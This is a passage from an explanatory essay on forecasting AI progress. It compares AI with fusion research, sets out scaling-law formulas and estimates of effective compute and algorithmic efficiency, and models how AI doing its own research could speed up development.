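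The record since then is mixed. AI has continued to improve at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, as the sceptics predicted. But many of them also doubted that language models would produce significant new ideas, and AI proved them wrong in at least one field by solving open problems in 2026. Models can also complete much longer tasks than they could in early 2025. This may have required exponential growth in compute, as the sceptics expected, but developers have so far been able to supply it.

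AGI may also not need one large breakthrough. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants cut the time 15-fold with 21 separate innovations across nearly every part of the system. Progress of this kind can't stall for lack of a single idea. A sceptic can reply that the contestants were improving something that already worked, and that inventing something new takes more than such improvements.

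The best recent support for this view is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on messy real work is widening. Four months at one company is a short record, and AI did improve over that time. But if the gap keeps growing, benchmark trends will increasingly overstate progress towards AGI.

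### Shortages of data and affordable compute

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The 12 members of the latest panel, which reported in November 2026, included Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has written of the "slow death of scaling". The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the previous five years but thinks scaling is running into limits on data and compute, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

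*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The study's panel expects developers to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This change in method need not slow progress. The panel also writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

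The panel had reason to be careful, because its predecessors expected in 2021 that AI would struggle with common-sense reasoning and language models soon proved them wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*. When the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, presented the new report, he revisited those predictions and asked why experts had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026).

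A shortage of good text would limit pretraining, but developers can partly avoid it by training models on their own attempts at tasks. A shortage of money would be harder to avoid because nearly every method, including longer reasoning, uses compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and expects the growth in compute and spending to continue through 2030. At that rate, costs would multiply about 500-fold in five years, so the panel is right that the trend must end at some point, but there is disagreement about when.

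### How closely AI resembles fusion

Jeffrey Heninger worked in the fusion industry before he turned to AI policy. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025), he notes that each field had about ten major players, both companies and governments, and that an impressive result in either cost about $1 billion. The two technologies differ considerably in other respects.

| Feature | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|
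| Value of partial success | No sales until a plant produces net electricity | Imperfect models already earn revenue |
| Threshold before use | A gain of about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers | None for many uses, but high reliability for unsupervised work |
| Next experiment | Decades for ITER, several years for private machines | Weeks or months for a large training run |
| Cost of the next step | Tens of billions of dollars for ITER, billions for private machines | Rises about 3.5-fold a year |
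| Major teams | About ten | About ten, mostly American and Chinese |
| Substitutes | Gas, fission, wind and solar power | Human labour and rival models |
| Theory | Known laws, with fitted formulas for plasma behaviour | Mostly fitted formulas |
| New obstacles | Instabilities, heat loss, wall damage, tritium supply | Scarce data, unreliable long tasks, work that is hard to check |
| Help with its own development | Almost none | AI writes code and helps run experiments |

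The most important difference is probably that partial success in AI is valuable. AI companies sell each model while they develop its successor, whereas tokamaks earned nothing. One reader of Heninger's essay thought that fusion had not yet had its "GPT-3 moment", referring to the 2020 language model that convinced many people that AI worked and started the race among developers. Most investment in AI has come since then, when investors could already see a working product.

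Even so, AI developers still depend on outside money. The AI100 panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel also finds no sign of AI's benefits in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If investors cut their funding, revenue could pay for running existing models and for some new training, but perhaps not for training runs that cost several times more each year. So AI could suffer a funding slowdown as fusion did, though a complete halt is much less likely.

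Short experiments also make AI less likely to slow down as fusion did. Tokamak researchers had to commit to ITER's basic design decades before they could test it with real fuel. When a training run disappoints, AI developers can change the method and try again within months. They can also test many ideas on small models first. Fusion researchers did the same with small tokamaks, but some effects, such as a burning plasma, appear only in a large machine. Some AI abilities or failures may also appear only in large models, but finding them takes much less time.

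New methods have also cut costs faster in AI than in fusion. The superconducting tape behind SPARC's strong magnets became practical in 2018. Heninger calculates that it cuts a reactor's volume and cost by a factor of eight, which made the first reactors affordable for private investors. Tokamak designers had waited decades for an improvement that large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better training methods and data cut the cost of developing AI models by a factor of three each year, or nine in two years. The tape also shows that a stalled technology can progress again when a new method removes the expense that stopped it.

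Fusion electricity would compete with electricity from other sources, so even a successful plant would have to be cheap. Heninger replies that very cheap fusion could transform the economy as the energy of the industrial revolution did, but nobody can yet know how far its cost would fall. Another reader calculated costs under the usual pattern, in which each doubling of production cuts the cost by the same percentage. At 20% per doubling, the thousandth plant would cost about 11% as much as the first, but the other 999 would have to be built before it. AI, by contrast, competes mainly with skilled human labour, which is expensive, and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. However, Marcus points out that rival companies know much the same methods and undercut each other's prices, so a useful technology may still earn its developers little.

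Competition may have helped AI to raise money. Heninger says fusion companies are cooperative and that the leading one, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, supplies the new tape to its competitors. He wonders whether fusion would have received more government funding if its researchers had presented it as a race, as the American space programme did. He also argues that racing is a choice, not an unavoidable result of incentives. If he is right, AI developers could choose to stop racing, and progress might slow for reasons unrelated to the technology.

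The sceptics' strongest evidence is in the table's entries on theory and obstacles. Tokamak researchers extended a fitted formula to conditions they had not tested, and it failed in 1981. AI developers are extrapolating in a similar way when they expect methods that work on checkable tasks to work on loosely defined projects. Their past success in overcoming obstacles is limited evidence that they will overcome new ones, because fusion researchers also overcame several, including the instabilities of the 1950s, before they met one that required a machine they could not afford.

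### How little warning a steep trend gives

A forecaster could not have predicted from the tokamak records of 1969 to 1978 that the next doublings would take almost three times as long. The final halt in the 1990s was easier to foresee, because progress had already been slowing for more than a decade.

Language models have improved rapidly since about 2019, which is slightly less time than fusion's fastest period lasted. Several measures of AI capability have also risen faster since 2023, and in that respect AI in 2026 looks more like fusion in 1978 than in 1990. AI's record so far is good evidence that a long slowdown has not already begun, but much weaker evidence that one won't begin in the next few years.

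Fusion is only one technology, though, and sceptics chose it because it disappointed. Its history shows that a steep trend can end without warning, but not how often that happens.

### Looking for the step where AI could stall

Those who reject the analogy reply that fusion stopped for an identifiable reason, the cost of a machine large enough to study a burning plasma. If AI is going to stall the same way, they argue, people should be able to identify the step that developers cannot take. This test is reasonable, but it works better for costs than for technical surprises. In 1976 fusion's planners could foresee the expense of larger tokamaks, but not the loss of confinement.

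One possible cause of a slowdown was that reinforcement learning could not keep growing as fast as it had. It began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total supply of compute. If it used 1% of the compute for a model, they could increase it fiftyfold and still leave half for pretraining. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep scaling it at the same rate. So far this has not caused an obvious slowdown, and METR's findings on Anthropic's models suggest that progress has accelerated.

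A shortage of money is a more plausible cause of a slowdown, and the closest parallel to fusion. Training compute has grown fivefold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier. If spending stopped growing, compute would double about every two years instead of every five months. Some forecasters expect this to happen around 2030, even if AI is commercially successful, because each further increase would require so much more money.

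That would be a large slowdown, but not a halt like the one in fusion. If better methods kept making training three times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, compared with 15-fold now. Growth could be slower than that, since researchers need compute to find and test better methods, or faster if AI did more of the research.

The third possible step is from checkable tasks to open-ended work, and no one can predict when developers will achieve it or how much it will cost. If they cannot, models would keep improving at proofs and at programs with automatic tests, but their performance on long, loosely defined projects would level off, and more spending might not help.

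## The case that progress will continue at its present pace

People who expect a steady pace agree with sceptics that scaling laws are patterns in data and not laws of nature. They trust these patterns more than sceptics do because the patterns have held through very large increases in compute, and developers are still adding more. They think AI improves predictably as long as its main inputs, compute and research effort, keep growing. 80,000 Hours expects both to grow quickly until at least 2028 and to reach bottlenecks around 2030.

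### Scaling laws and their formulas

In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, trained neural networks to translate, recognise speech, classify images and predict text. In each field the error followed a power law, so multiplying the training data by a given factor always cut the error by the same percentage. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to make it fall faster as the data grew.

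Researchers call a language model's prediction error its loss. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss also fell as a power law with the number of parameters and with compute. When they used compute as efficiently as they could, the relationship was

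loss ∝ compute<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11% (a factor of 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89). A hundred times as much cuts it by 21%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Each further 11% fall therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last, as sceptics complain, but developers know roughly how far the loss will fall before they pay for the compute.

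Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models and in 2022 published a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

loss = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Fitting the formula to the results gives E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is a floor set by the part of the text that no model could predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data.

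Kaplan's team had recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that parameters and data should grow about equally. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Its new model, Chinchilla, used about as much compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Chinchilla also did better on most tests. Fitted formulas have misled people in AI too, as the tokamak formula did in 1981, but this correction led to better models for about the same compute.

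Many researchers at first underrated how much models could gain from a lower loss. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the common reaction was disappointment that a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 scored only moderately better. According to the essayist Gwern in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, opinion changed within months, once people had tried the model. Gwern wrote in 2022 that "the curves have not bent".

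### From better prediction to new abilities

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

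The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. This difference compounds, so across 100 tokens the model becomes e<sup>15</sup>, or about three million, times as likely to produce the text that followed. Gains in reliability compound in the same way on long tasks, because one mistake can ruin the whole task.

A model's average loss can also fall only slightly while a rarely needed skill improves a great deal. Memorising facts lowers the loss quickly because facts help predict many tokens. Gwern points out that getting a reasoning question right helps only rarely, so a model has to learn an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes the best way to reduce its loss further.

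The formula does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Pachocki writes that for the earlier models this was not at all clear in advance. He expects further important abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Experts have also been wrong about what models cannot learn. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer such a question with some consistency, and GPT-4 answered it easily.

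Gwern's own forecasts from 2022 were right about the trend but only partly right about what it would bring. Gwern expected large gains from having models write out their reasoning, and thought mathematics might be close to a sudden advance. Both happened. But Gwern expected the largest companies to keep their best models away from the public, which ChatGPT's success soon made untenable. Gwern also expected models to learn continually while in use, which developers had still not put into practice by 2025.

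The link between loss and ability may also be weaker than Pachocki suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so models could reach a lower loss and get better at mathematics at the same time without one causing the other. No one knows how close the models are to the lowest possible loss. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as they approach it, but he expects each small drop to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

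### How effective compute grows

The scaling laws describe the effect of more compute when methods stay the same. They can be applied to years in which methods also improve by using effective compute, which counts better methods as additional compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the 2020 formula implies that the loss falls by about 12% a year and halves in five and a half years. 80,000 Hours calculates that by around 2028 developers could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, the same multiple as between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

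Estimates of training compute are uncertain because most companies keep the figures secret. Efficiency is even harder to measure. The simplest way is to pick an old result and see how much compute it takes to match it later. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

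Language models have no single old result that remains a useful target for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose lead author is Anson Ho, instead starts from an equation for a model's score on a combined scale of capability:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The term k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho's team compared models of different sizes within three Meta model families, where each family used a single training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of e<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

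Small errors in k change this answer greatly. Each family had only four models, and the families' separate estimates were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year. With statistical error included, they range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews several such studies and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Nearly all the studies miss much of the improvement in reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about the compute it uses.

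If training compute grows fourfold a year, these estimates imply very different totals:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of growth from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 33% |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 62% |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 74% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the two factors multiply. Forecasters can avoid some of this uncertainty by extending the trend in capability itself. Ho's team did this in late 2025 and projected that by October 2028 the best models would improve by three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They converted this improvement to a time horizon of about 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But such a forecast works only if whatever has driven the trend continues.

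### How new training methods took over

OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, according to Mowshowitz's reading of Pachocki's figures. He mentions a concern that changes in measurement may have distorted the curve, though he doubts it. Yet the company's models became much more capable during those years. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how:

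| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o, and its better pretraining raised its score by ten points. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base model, which raised the score by more than 15 points without changing the pretraining loss. Pretraining still worked, but reinforcement learning had become a better use of money.

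OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on programming problems kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. Developers then built agents on reasoning models, and these agents became widely useful to programmers in early 2026. Pretraining also began to improve quickly again that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was well ahead of the trend, probably because of an unusually large pretraining run. However, Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that developers may be unable to sustain such a large increase in compute.

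80,000 Hours argues that new methods have followed old ones because researchers can tell when a method is giving smaller returns and start looking for another. New methods should therefore keep arriving while compute and talent grow. It counts a new source of progress every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about every ten years.

Scale may also make new methods possible. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have wasted compute because the model was too weak to learn from its attempts. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. If larger models regularly make old ideas practical, the timing of reinforcement learning was not just luck.

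However, there are very few cases to learn from. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents might count as three successes in three attempts, or as one success in one attempt, because the second and third grew out of the first. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, gives (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). By this rule, the chance that the next method arrives in time is 80% on the first count and 67% on the second. People also tend to notice a succession of methods only when it works.

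Looking for a new method also doesn't guarantee finding one soon. When heating weakened the confinement of plasma in tokamaks, researchers discovered H-mode by accident within a year, but they waited decades for superconducting tape that made strong magnets cheap. Large advances in AI may be rare too. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, most of the improvement in efficiency from older to modern networks came from just two changes: adopting the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Hoffmann's new balance between parameters and data.

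The next source of progress may already be taking over from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now uses most of training compute, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can no longer grow by taking a larger share. But some recent models keep improving when they work on a problem for much longer than they did in training, as Tillman (2026) describes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. He expects better management of a model's working memory and large teams of agents to extend this further.

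The history suggests that researchers will probably find a new method when an old one stops producing gains, but not that the new method will be equally effective. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, shortly before the first reasoning models. A forecaster who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the progress that followed. Those who predict a steady pace have to assume that this increase was a one-time change, and the next change of method could just as easily slow progress.

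### Whether compute drives progress

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the recent growth in AI capability mainly to algorithmic progress, whereas supporters of scaling often call AI progress compute-driven. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including some that were among the best in the world when they appeared.

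That total includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong note *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One commenter points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, but the figure is still surprisingly low. In March 2025 Anthropic told the programmer Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10<sup>26</sup> model and that its future models would be much bigger.

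Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that outsiders have generally overestimated the company's training compute. If they thought a model had used three times as much compute as it did, they also underestimated the efficiency of its methods threefold. The same proportional error every year would not affect the estimated growth rates, but a growing error would make compute seem more important than it was.

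Ho's estimate fits Kaplan's account fairly well. With efficiency growing sixfold a year and compute fourfold, better methods supply slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. The word "dominated" implies a larger share, which is also within the wide range of estimates.

Better data may account for much of the gain in efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Improvements in data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient. That is less than a twofold gain per year, well below most estimates for the leading companies. However, their largest experiments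 used only 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, and the study did not cover secret methods or reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible at all. As models grow, training can become unstable or exhaust the chips' memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the related point that chips are hard to keep fully occupied when a developer links more of them together. Researchers may work hard just to keep the same share of chips busy, yet outsiders record only an increase in compute. Simply dividing progress into compute and methods therefore gives researchers too little credit in some respects.

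In other respects it gives them too much, because some methods become valuable only with more compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> calculations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although that is far beyond the scale the researchers tested. Efficiency can therefore appear to improve every year even if nobody invents anything, because developers use the same design at a larger scale.

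Compute may matter most through the experiments that lead to better methods. An idea that helps a small model often fails in a large one, so researchers need large tests to find out which ideas are worth using. Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

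rate of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises the rate by 46%, and a company with fixed research compute would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double it. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, but this does not rule out research compute as a cause. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive. Allowing for that expansion lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. This argument relies partly on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of its compute purchases.

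If research compute is so important, progress could continue for some time without larger training runs, but it would still require more chips. The importance of research compute would also explain how the pace could stay steady while spending rises, since researchers need more experiments to find each new improvement as the easier ones run out. They could maintain the same yearly gain only while their compute and labour kept growing. A shortage of chips or money would slow them down even if no single training run had reached its limit.

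### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train models with the methods of 2020, 2023 and 2026 at several levels of compute, as Patel and Han did on a small scale. If the newer methods gave the same advantage at every level, the gains would come from better ideas and data. If the advantage grew steeply with compute, much of the measured algorithmic progress would depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small in companies' own figures, because they probably measure progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

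A pause in the growth of training runs would provide another test. Ho's team estimates that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when compute grows as well. A fall to roughly 0.3 would support their estimate of how much each contributes. If progress hardly slowed, training compute would matter less than they think, but growth in research compute might still explain the progress. To find out, researchers would need to compare companies whose research compute grew at different rates while their staff and use of AI grew similarly. If efficiency improved just as quickly at companies whose research compute had stopped growing, the argument that experiments limit the pace would fail.

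Outsiders cannot yet make that comparison because companies publish little about how they divide their chips between training and experiments. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's investigators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

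## The case that AI will speed up its own development

People who expect AI progress to accelerate think AI will do a growing share of the research, and do it better with each new model. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and people who expect a steady pace assume that companies will keep adding researchers and chips to make up for this. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

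### The self-improvement loop

An AI company uses its latest model in its own research. The model writes code, prepares training data and runs experiments, some of which lead to better training methods. With the same chips, the company can then train a more capable model, or run more copies of a model as good as the old one. It uses the new model or the extra copies in the next round of research.

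While people direct the work, their number and judgement limit its speed. If AI could do all of it, a company could add researchers by improving its software, which here means everything except the chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In 2025 the chips that had trained a leading model could run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies, and Forethought expected many millions within a few years. The first AI researchers might need so much computing time to match an expert that only a few thousand could work at once, but better software would soon reduce the time they need. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation would cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about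 six months to one or two.

In a simplified example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

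Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many would fit into the first eight months. Forethought does not expect this to happen, because software would approach physical limits first, but AI could improve enormously before then.

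### The mathematics of the loop

Economists use a similar model for research in general. In its simplest form,

software level ∝ (cumulative research effort)<sup>r</sup>

The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. It follows that each doubling of software takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good also supplies twice as much effort each month. Each doubling therefore takes

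2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Time to improve 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 21, 15, 11, 7.5 | 84 days |
| 1 | 1.00 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 days |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1. But even with an r of 0.7, software improves 32-fold in ten months. Forethought compares this with a year of AI progress at the 2025 pace, including the gains from additional chips. So even if progress is bound to slow down, it could still be very rapid for a year, at a time when AI can already do the work of its own developers.

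The value of r would also change over time, and it must eventually fall to zero, when no amount of research can improve the software further. Forethought sees no reason why this limit should be just above the level of human researchers, since people were merely the first species intelligent enough to do science.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Across many kinds of computer algorithm, for example, efficiency typically improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. Dividing one by the other gives an r of about 4. Forethought also collects more careful estimates, which Epoch AI made for particular fields:

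| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The image recognition estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI. It measures the cost of training, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the cost of running them. It also measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, which doesn't account for any change in their ability or in the chips they had.

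Forethought thinks these figures leave out much of the progress in AI. They include savings in compute, but not new abilities or better ways of using a model after training. Including either one might double the estimate, so Forethought's best guess is an r between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had more compute to experiment with every year. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.71 times as long. We therefore cannot tell from these estimates whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

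Recent data on language models do not narrow the range of r much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. If effort triples but efficiency grows tenfold, as in Epoch AI's best guess, r is 2.1. If efficiency only doubles, r is 0.63. The economic model may also fail, because economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that doubles every few months.

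### Experiments, time and friction

AI research takes experiments as well as ideas, and a larger AI workforce can't run more experiments on the same chips unless each experiment uses less compute. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

The effect of this limit depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If doubling labour alone raises research output by 46%, as in Tadepalli's formula, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for each doubling to take less time than the last. Forethought replies that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the loop again accelerates whenever r is above 1. AI researchers could also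 find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute.

But new ideas often work in small models and fail in large ones, so the smallest experiments may not be enough. Growing computing power also lets researchers look for easy improvements at each new scale, whereas with a fixed number of chips they would use up the improvements available at one scale. To measure how far labour can replace experiments, Whitfill and Wu compared how AI companies responded to changes in relative prices. Their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

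A lack of data could also slow the loop. AI can produce its own training data for tasks whose results can be checked. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that AI may need new methods to learn from much less data before it can improve as easily at other work.

Even with enough compute and data, each round of AI improving AI takes time, and training a leading model can take months. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still increase effective compute tenfold.

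The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the time each round of AI self-improvement takes is the main limit on how explosive the process can be. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until someone has built it. If a round never takes less than some minimum time, AI can make only a finite number of improvements before any given date. If each round took a month and doubled the software's efficiency, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year, but the doublings would not get any closer together.

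Even if each round of AI improving AI is shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. If the first takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. But if they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth round taking 12/n months, the total time grows without limit. Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to get the length of a round close to zero. AI can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the whole system, and there is soon little left to improve in them. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

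Ord considers it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research and speed up as machines took over. It would then hold steady at a much faster pace, limited by how quickly AI could complete each round of improvement, before leveling off near some limit. He does not find this reassuring, because even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that friction grows with the scale of the work. For example, a larger group of AI agents may duplicate one another's work and spend more effort on coordination. With an r of 1.4, as in image recognition, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last. But if doubling the number of agents raised useful effort by only 62%, each doubling would take about as long as the last.

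Human researchers also duplicate work, so past data on r already include some of this friction. It is unclear whether large teams of agents lose more of their effort this way than people do. Agents can share information quickly, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes and try the same ideas. In a follow-up to his essay on the loop, Naam argued that such teams are less effective than many people believe, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion.

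### How much research AI does now

The most direct figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff gave to agents and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Among tasks of two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Their success rate also depended on the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

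The overall figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The agents improved more than the figures suggest if researchers gave them harder work as trust grew, and less if researchers learned which tasks suited them. Agents working unaided also remain unreliable on longer projects. At a 46% success rate, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row about 2% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. The same agent could be very useful if a researcher corrected its mistakes after each task.

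OpenAI's researchers evidently find AI agents worth using. Willison (2026) noted from OpenAI's chart that the median researcher's spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. In November it was $2,400 a day at list prices. This growth suggests that agents have become much more valuable, although OpenAI may also be paying more for each additional bit of progress. Naam takes the second view and sees sharply diminishing returns in these numbers.

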